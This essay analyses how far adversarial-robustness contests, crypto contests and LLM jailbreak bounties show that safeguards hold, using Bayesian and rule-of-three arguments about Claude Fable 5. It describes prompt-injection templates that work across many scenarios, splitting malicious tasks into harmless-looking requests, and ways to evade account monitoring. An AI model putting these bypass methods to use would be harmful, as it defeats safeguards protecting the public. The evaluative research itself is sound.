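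Most of the strongest models in the comparison used some form of adversarial training, but the best model on handwritten digits was trained with a method that lets developers prove how robust a network is. Randomized defenses did badly, as they had after the 2017 contest. In seven of nine tests, their accuracy was more than 10 points lower than their developers had reported.

But adversarial training does not guarantee robustness. Tramèr and colleagues found that combining it with a new defense often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. The new component can weaken the attack used in training, so the model never learns to resist a strong one. The unstable TRADES runs failed in a similar way. Image methods held when the training attack kept finding the model's real weaknesses and collapsed when it didn't. This explanation fits every retested image method in the table and has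 a clear mechanism, but it rests on a handful of cases.

### Choosing the best of many entries

Even if every test is fair, the top score in a large contest is likely to be too high. Suppose 100 teams enter equally good defenses that would each classify 60% of images correctly under future attacks. How well each defense happens to suit the contest's attacks then raises or lowers its score by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points.

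The best of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 72.5%. Against new attacks it scores 60%, like all the others, a drop of about 12.5 points even though it has no special weakness.

In a real contest some defenses are better than others. Write $\mu$ for the average score, $\sigma_t$ for the standard deviation of true robustness and $\sigma_f$ for that of the fit. If both follow normal distributions and are independent, the expected true robustness of a defense with score $s$ is

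$$\mu + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_f^2}\,(s - \mu)$$

If both standard deviations are 5 points, half of any lead over the average is real:

| Entries | Winner's expected score | Expected true robustness | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.2% | 64.1% | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 77.7% | 68.9% | 8.9 points |

With more entries, the winner is better, but its score also overstates its robustness by more. Testing on more images does not fix this, because the overstatement comes from the choice of attacks. With 5,000 images, the random choice of images moved a score like TSAIL's by only about 0.3 points.

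Selection may explain some of TSAIL's three-point lead, but not its collapse. If luck had been the main cause, the winner should have fallen much further than the teams just behind it. Instead, the strongest attack without queries brought all of the top three below 10%. They shared the weakness of changing the image before classifying it, an approach that worked well against the attacks of 2017. The example above treats each entry's fit as independent, so it leaves out the possibility that a contest favours a whole family of defenses.

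### Defenses that no contest selected

Winners may have failed as often as other defenses did. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. Reported robustness fell by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for 8, and the median loss was about 4 points. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all 13 defenses they studied and left most of them no more robust than a model without the defense.

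Four image methods from the contests have white-box retests that allow a rough comparison. The denoiser and random resizing lost all or nearly all their accuracy, while TRADES lost 3.4 points and DDN training lost 1.2. Two large losses out of four is a higher rate than the 13 out of 49 (27%) in the AutoAttack sample, but the difference could be due to chance. If each contest method had a 27% chance of a large loss, two or more of the four would have one about 29% of the time. The winners did better than the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied, but not measurably better or worse than the AutoAttack sample.

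This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only four cases. Both collapses also come from 2017 and both survivals from 2018, when methods, rules and attackers' knowledge had all changed. The starting figures differ too. For TRADES and DDN training, the loss is measured from the developers' own white-box result rather than from a contest score.

The samples are not random either. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses to illustrate different ideas, not by result, and took only one where they expected several to fail in the same way. Their total is therefore a better measure of how many ideas failed than of what share of all defenses would fail. Croce and Hein relied on developers to release or send their models, and several did not reply. Both groups tested k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest signals in each layer of a network, so their totals overlap.

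That defense also shows why the AutoAttack totals are a minimum. Its developers reported 52.4% accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues lowered it further, to 7.4%, by running one of AutoAttack's four attacks from 30 random starts instead of one.

According to Croce and colleagues, researchers routinely try new attacks on TRADES's public models, so often that some attacks may have become too specialised for them. Lack of attention therefore does not explain why TRADES has survived, but it may be why nobody has reported breaking Moraes's entry or most winners outside image classification.

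Peer review also selects defenses, and it can miss errors that a rival team would find at once. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a paper that reported over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change each pixel by half its range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can get more than about 10% of the ten digits right. Carlini changed one line of the test code and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers sent two revised versions, and he broke each with another one-line change.

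Incentives partly explain such failures. As Carlini points out, a researcher who breaks their own defense has nothing to publish. In a contest, rivals earn points for breaking it, so contests probably catch crude mistakes better than peer review. The 2017 result shows that a contest can still miss a weakness if every attacker overlooks it.

### The comparison with cryptography

Brendel and colleagues wrote that the real test of a model, "just like in cryptography", is how well it withstands attacks designed specifically against it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) selects cryptographic standards in public contests. Designers publish their full specifications, and anyone then has several years to look for weaknesses. Candidates can drop out when someone breaks them.

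These contests produce many failures too. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) tracked the 69 systems entered in NIST's contest for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures. He counted a system as broken if breaking its smallest version was known to be easier than finding a key for AES-128, a widely used cipher, by brute force.

| Group of candidates | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
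|---|---|---|
| All entries from 2017 | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Unbroken and chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken but not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) |

The systems that NIST chose failed more often than the ones it rejected. Bernstein calculates that choosing at random would have produced a result this bad less than 1% of the time. NIST did not necessarily choose badly, because researchers have more reason to attack a system that may become a standard, and weaknesses in rejected systems may have gone unnoticed. Robustness retests have the same bias, since a famous winner attracts more attackers than a lower-ranked entry.

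Rainbow, a signature scheme, and SIKE, an encryption scheme, were among the ten. Researchers demonstrated attacks on both in 2022. The attack on SIKE took an hour on a laptop and came only a few weeks after NIST had kept the scheme in the contest for a fourth round.

HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST contest, had survived two years of expert review when an AI model found a better attack on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find the attack, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with it did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would allow an attack, and the model found such a symmetry, which HAWK's designers had not known attackers could use.

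An attack on the smallest version of HAWK reduced the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key by a factor of about 67 million, from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. Anthropic published the attack on July 28, 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's team confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day.

Other winners have lasted, such as AES, the cipher that NIST chose through a contest and made a standard in 2001. The improved attack that Anthropic's model found works on only 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and needs about $2^{105}$ chosen messages, far more than anyone could collect.

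The analogy to cryptography supports publishing defenses and letting people attack them for a long time, but it fails in several ways. For example, an attacker who knows a cipher's full design still lacks the user's key, whereas a white-box attacker on an image classifier has everything the defender has.

Cryptographers can also add a safety margin by using larger keys. The larger versions of HAWK remained impractical to attack, and doubling the key size would have restored the intended security, though it would have removed much of the scheme's appeal. Defenders of classifiers have no comparable setting. Giving robustness more weight in TRADES lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and attackers can still fool the network on about half of the images.

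Cryptography and adversarial robustness also define failure differently. Bernstein counts a system as broken if an attack would take $2^{97}$ operations, which nobody can carry out. By any similar standard, every image classifier in the table is broken, including the ones that held. Cryptographers run contests to find a system that does not fail in practice, but the winner of a robustness contest is at best the defense that fails least.

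### Contest rules linked to survival

The table ranks contest rules by the type of evidence linking them to whether a winning defense survives later attacks: an experiment, a comparison between contests, or only a plausible argument.

| Rule | Evidence | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can adapt to the particular defense | The same network did far worse once attackers used its weights; attacks with queries came closer to white-box strength | Strong |
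| Attackers use varied methods, including some made with earlier winners in mind | Smoothing and resizing defeated the denoiser at the contest's own pixel limit | Strong for image cleaning, untested elsewhere |
| A defense's score depends on the most damaging attack for each image | Both tournaments with this rule chose adversarial training, but methods had improved too | Moderate |
| Defenses must be deterministic and keep no memory | Randomized defenses often fail later; only one tournament had the rule | Moderate for randomness, weak for memory |
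| Teams can resubmit over several months | Attacks improved during the contests, but the 2017 contest also had practice rounds | Weak |
| Attackers have more computing time | A fast attack did nearly as well as slow ones in 2017 | Very weak for images |
| Attackers have more tries | Success against language models rises steeply with repeated attempts | Strong for the measured rate, unknown for survival |

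*RobustBench*, which runs a permanent ranking instead of a contest, bans randomness and also excludes models whose gradients are mostly zero and models that solve an optimization problem for each image. Standard attacks tend to make both kinds of model look more robust than they are. These rules would have excluded the 2017 randomization entry but admitted TSAIL's denoiser, which is deterministic and has usable gradients. A standard white-box attack on the whole system would then have exposed the denoiser's weakness.

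Releasing the code also matters because it makes independent retests possible, though it cannot make a defense stronger. The Adversarial Vision Challenge required teams to publish their code before they could appear in the final ranking. Amazon's controls on its contest model make independent retests difficult.

None of the contests in the table ranked defenses by how well they withstood attackers who had read their code. The 2018 organisers came closest with their white-box check, but they ran it after the ranking was final and used standard gradient attacks. A contest could publish its leading defenses and give attackers several months to study them before choosing a winner. Cryptographic contests suggest that even this process would miss some weaknesses, but it would test defenses in the way that exposed weaknesses in the 2017 winners.

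## How strongly does a contest result support a claim that a model resists misuse?

A successful attack proves that a defense has a weakness, even if many earlier attempts failed. If nobody breaks a defense during a contest, the defense may be robust, or it may have a weakness that the contestants missed, as most of the 2017 contestants missed the one in TSAIL's denoiser. A contest without a successful attack is therefore evidence of robustness only if the contestants would probably have broken a weak defense.

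Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Write $R$ for a robust defense, $W$ for a weak one and $U$ for going unbroken:

$$P(R \mid U) = \frac{P(U \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(U \mid R)\,P(R) + P(U \mid W)\,P(W)}$$

Suppose that a defense has a 10% chance of being robust before the contest, which is not unduly harsh given how many published defenses have failed. Suppose also that a robust defense has a 90% chance of going unbroken. If half of all weak defenses go unbroken too, the probability that this one is robust rises only to 17%:

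$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.54} \approx 17\%$$

If only 5% of weak defenses go unbroken, it rises to 67%. The table gives the results for other starting points.

| Chance of being robust before the contest | If half of weak defenses go unbroken | If 5% of weak defenses go unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 67% |
| 30% | 44% | 89% |
| 50% | 64% | 95% |

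A break is strong evidence against robustness in either kind of contest. Under the same assumptions, it lowers the probability of robustness from 10% to about 2% in the contest that misses half of weak defenses, and to about 1% in the other.

The best way to estimate how many weak defenses a contest misses is to look at how the same contestants did against other defenses. Contestants in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest broke all 22 models, so a 23rd model that withstood them would have been impressive. But so few teams came near beating the combined defenses in LLMail-Inject's second phase that a weaker combination might have lasted too. Organisers can also test contestants by entering a defense they know is weak. The baseline defenses in the 2017 image contest and the 2020 malware contest partly served this purpose, although beating a baseline with an obvious fault doesn't prove that contestants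 would find a subtle one.

A second contest helps if its attackers would find different weaknesses. If each contest independently misses half of weak defenses, passing both raises the 10% to 26%. If the same attackers return with the same methods, the second contest adds very little.

### Repeated attempts

In Dziemian and colleagues' indirect prompt injection contest, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,000. Dziemian and colleagues point out that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a low rate can matter.

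Real attempts are not independent. The repeated-attempt tests of Claude and GPT models suggest that, because scenarios differ, this calculation makes the defense look weaker than it is. If the successes behind the 0.5% were spread evenly over the 13 of 37 scenarios in which contestants broke Opus 4.5, each attempt in those scenarios would succeed 1.4% of the time, and attempts in the other 24 would never succeed.

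| Attempts in one randomly chosen scenario | Same chance in all 37 scenarios | All successes in 13 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 35% |

The same thing happens for any mix of easy and hard scenarios. Each extra attempt adds less to the chance of at least one success than the one before it, and these gains shrink fastest where the attack is easiest. The function $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave in $p$, so its average over several scenarios is never higher than its value at the average $p$.

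An attacker who can choose the scenario does better than this average. In one of the 13 weak scenarios, 100 attempts would have a 76% chance of at least one success.

Learning also helps the attacker. Dziemian and colleagues found that one attack template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked with minimal changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply when contestants discovered templates that worked widely. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 agent contest, one reusable message succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, and the attacker only had to insert a harmful task into it. An average attack success rate measured mostly before such a discovery understates how often later attacks will succeed.

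In the repeated-attempt tests, differences between scenarios apparently mattered more than learning, but those tests allowed at most 100 attempts. Learning could matter more over months, with attackers sharing what works.

### Zero breaks and the rule of three

If $n$ attempts all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. A standard upper limit is the rate at which $n$ failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

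$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the testing firm 10a Labs sent the model more than 6,700 prompts about cyberattacks and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. When no attempt succeeds, statisticians can estimate an upper limit on the success rate by dividing three by the number of attempts, which is called the rule of three. By this rule, the success rate for prompts of this kind is probably below 0.045%, or about one in 2,200.

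The rule also gives only a loose upper limit on the success rate in the 24 scenarios where no attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on the model, or 320 per scenario if spread evenly. Zero successes in 320 attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 0.9%, which is above the model's average. Pooling the 24 scenarios lowers the limit to about 0.04%, but only if they are equally hard to attack. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once.

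The rule assumes that future attempts will be like past ones, and a universal jailbreak violates this assumption. Suppose that 6,700 prompts fail and the next one reveals a method that works on nearly every request. Anyone who has the method then succeeds almost every time, so the 0.045% limit no longer applies. The important questions are how long it will take someone to find such a method and whether the developer will learn of it before it spreads.

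Hours of work are therefore a better measure than prompts. By the same rule, if $T$ hours of testing produce no universal jailbreak, testers like these probably find fewer than $3/T$ per hour. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, sent Fable 5.1 over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The rate is therefore probably below one per 2,200 requests, but that could still mean one about every 25 hours.

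### How misuse differs from a contest

Contestants and criminals differ in skill and in what they stand to gain. Anthropic's 2025 bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. A gang that extorts companies could earn much more from one. Most criminals are probably worse at jailbreaking than the best contestants, but a contest does not necessarily attract the best. Dziemian and colleagues believe that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. Without them, every model might have looked more robust.

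A developer's own bounty may also miss jailbreaks that outsiders have found, because the finders may keep them to themselves or report them elsewhere. After the export controls on Claude Fable 5, 0DIN, which runs its own bounty programme, announced that it had already collected eleven jailbreaks. 0DIN has a commercial interest in announcing this, and the number means little without knowing how serious the jailbreaks were.

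Contest tasks simulate real harm because organisers cannot ask people to commit crimes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes test tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability, developing ransomware and compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that if contestants failed, it would probably be because of the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability. The tasks therefore do not measure how much more damage a stronger model could do once somebody gets past its safeguards. A real attack also involves choosing a target and avoiding the police, which can make it harder than the contest task.

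In one respect, the contest task was harder than a real attack. Contestants in the Fable 5 bounty could call other models, but Fable had to do all the key intellectual work. Real attackers can divide the work however they like. Trajectory Labs tried this on Fable 5.1 by splitting attacks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In ten sessions, Fable answered such requests, which never revealed the overall goal. Four of these sessions led to a working exploit, and in all four a less capable model supplied critical parts.

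Anthropic does not consider these serious breaks, because it expects that weaker models could get similar results without Fable. Testers could check this by giving a weaker model the same tasks with and without Fable's answers. If the answers made a large difference, the safeguards would have a weakness that does not show up under the bounty's rules.

The system may also change after the contest. Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 before restoring access in July. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1, released in September, would search source code for vulnerabilities for any user, and its successor followed in November (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude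 Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Loosening a safeguard that mostly blocks harmless requests can be reasonable, but a test of the stricter version is then weaker evidence about the current one.

Attackers can now use AI models to do much of their work, and developers have started to test for this. In an internal Anthropic test, a model without safety training plays the attacker and tries to get the defended model to complete an offensive task. The attacker may make up to 400 calls, learns when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automated system checks whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did.

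Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its public contests. Shade could not get Fable 5.1 to produce a working exploit in any of 24 scenarios. It also failed to get useful answers to any of 100 harmful questions, though by the rule of three its true success rate could still be as high as 3%. These tests are small compared with FAR.AI's several hundred thousand prompts, and a well-funded attacker could run far more than 400 calls.

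Bounties leave out account monitoring, which is the main difference that favors the defender, because a company can ban a customer who keeps triggering the safeguards. Suppose each flagged attempt has a 1% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker who needs 50 flagged attempts would complete them without being banned 61% of the time, but one who needs 500 would do so less than 1% of the time. A defense that multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by ten would be very useful, even though contestants could eventually beat it.

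An attacker with many accounts can avoid much of this. Monitoring is also less effective against tasks split across several requests, because each request is of a kind the developer allows. The launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, says that Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that span many requests. No public contest has tested how well this works.

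### How developers and governments use the results

Anthropic has published the most about how it uses bounties. It tied the 2025 bounty to its ASL-3 deployment standard, a set of protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires for models above a certain level of risk. For Fable 5, it reported the bounty results as part of the case for releasing the model to the public.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an outside bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible and says its goal is to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they cause harm at scale. In the system card, Anthropic says it expects its cybersecurity classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.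 A contest can test that claim, which is much more modest than the claim that the model resists misuse.

The system card also includes a statement from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested the final launch version. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. About two days later, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to complete one. The institute warned that these results were interim and that the time its testers needed did not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models. They spent part of that time adapting their methods to long tasks.

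For Fable 5.1, Anthropic made a different claim, that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. The term comes from a draft scale that Anthropic published after redeploying Fable 5. The scale rates a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
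- How easily can an attacker obtain it?

The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic can raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

The scale helps a company decide how urgently to respond, but it complicates claims about robustness. A jailbreak that a trusted tester keeps confidential scores zero on the fourth question, so a universal jailbreak found in a private bounty may fall short of "critical" partly because it is still secret. "No critical jailbreak" is therefore a weaker claim than "no universal jailbreak", though Trajectory Labs did not find a universal one either.

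The first question depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today it would score zero, although the model would be doing the same thing. So a safeguard's rating can improve over time only because weaker models have improved.

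Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether a break happened. A few days after Fable 5's launch, a researcher announced a jailbreak. Kovacs reports that Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A common scale would make such disputes easier to settle, especially if somebody other than the developer applied it.

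OpenAI and Google DeepMind sponsored Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest alongside Anthropic, so outsiders have attacked their models under the same rules as Anthropic's. There is less evidence that OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses bounty results to justify a release, since neither is known to have published results from its own bounties.

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, coordinated the judging of the 2025 agent contest, and their experts handled appeals. After the later indirect injection contest, both institutes received all the attacks, while each developer received only those on its own models and on open-weight ones. The institutes can therefore check whether a new model resists attacks that its developer may never have seen.

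The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that helps developers meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic follows it through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers a California law on frontier AI. Under this framework, Anthropic uses outside evaluators, whose findings contribute to its risk assessments and launch decisions. Anthropic still ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 itself.

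The June export controls, the most consequential government decision about Fable 5, followed the Amazon researchers' bypass rather than a contest. That bypass didn't contradict the bounty result because it wasn't a universal jailbreak. But officials evidently cared about narrower breaks than the headline claim covered.

### Are contests theater?

Critics of red-teaming call it theater because they think it reassures the public without reducing the risk. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* describes both views of Fable 5's release. Supporters say that bounties, outside testers and restricted access together are the closest thing the industry has to a responsible standard. Critics say that classifiers only delay the problem and that no form of red-teaming has reliably predicted what real attackers will do.

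The criticism has some basis in how companies run bounties. The developer usually chooses the tasks, pays the testers, decides what counts as a break and writes the summary. Without lying, it could define failure so narrowly that a bad result is almost impossible. By Bayes' rule, passing such a test provides no evidence of robustness if a weak defense is as likely to pass as a robust one.

Companies probably don't stage these contests only to reassure people, because several have gone badly for them. Contestants in Gray Swan's agent contests broke the sponsors' models, and participants in Anthropic's public demonstration broke its classifiers. Anthropic also published the UK institute's progress against Fable 5 on the day it released the model.

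Contests also have the advantage of drawing more, and more varied, participants than most other outside tests. A company that hires two testing firms gets the methods those firms know, while a public contest with hundreds of participants may attract someone with an unusual idea and no prior connection to the company. In the indirect injection contest, four of the five attack templates that worked most widely each came from a single participant.

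The critics' point about prediction is harder to answer, because companies rarely publish how often real misuse succeeds. Anthropic did report, in its reply to the researcher's claim, that a review of recent usage found nobody getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. Such reviews could eventually show whether models that do well in contests are also misused less. But the misuse that matters most is the kind the developer's detectors missed, and a review that relies on similar detectors may miss it again.

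A company learns from a contest when it publishes the successful breaks and fixes the weaknesses. The criticism that contests are theater applies more to a company that reports only the number of hours without a successful break, because people need more information than that to judge the result.

### A checklist for contest claims

The claim that Fable 5's bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours is a good test case because Anthropic published many of the details. The table lists eight questions to ask about such a claim and the answers for Fable 5.

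| Question | Answer for Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| What counts as a break? | A prompt, script or program that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Narrower jailbreaks do not contradict the claim. |
| Which system did people attack? | Fable 5 in a private competition, and Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards in a public one. |
| Was the model able to do the tasks? | Probably, since weaker models usually could. |
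| Would these people have broken a weak system? | Unknown. The launch announcement gives no bounty result for a weaker system. |
| How much work did they do? | Over 1,000 hours. |
| What did the rules rule out? | Leaving the key intellectual work to another model. |
| What did other testers find? | The UK institute made partial progress within days. |
| Is it still the same system? | No. Anthropic has since changed the safeguards and released two newer versions. |

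The second answer weakens the claim somewhat. The public competition had received about 100,000 attempts by June 5, but these targeted Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The two models' safeguards used the same classifier, but their first filters were trained differently. The launch announcement does not break down the 1,000 hours by competition. According to SC Media, one of the tests Anthropic reported involved an earlier version of the safeguards.

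The other outside tests partly make up for the missing comparison with a weaker system. One of Anthropic's partners sent several models single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests and was the most robust model tested. This is good evidence that its safeguards stop known techniques. However, the UK institute's testers took only hours to develop their own jailbreak that worked on single questions.

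The hours can also go into Bayes' rule. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak is compatible with testers finding one every 333 hours on average, which is less than a week's work for ten people. Suppose that robust safeguards last 10,000 hours on average before someone finds a universal jailbreak. They would then survive 1,000 hours about 90% of the time. How much the result proves depends on how long weak safeguards last:

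| Average time until someone breaks weak safeguards | Chance that they survive 1,000 hours | Probability that Fable 5's are robust, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 hours | 14% | 43% |
| 2,000 hours | 61% | 14% |

The bounty is therefore fairly good evidence that the June safeguards were not ones that testers break within a few hundred hours, but little evidence that they would last 10,000 hours on average rather than 2,000. Raising the probability of the 10,000-hour average from 10% to 67% would take about 7,200 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, and even safeguards that good would pass that test only about half the time.
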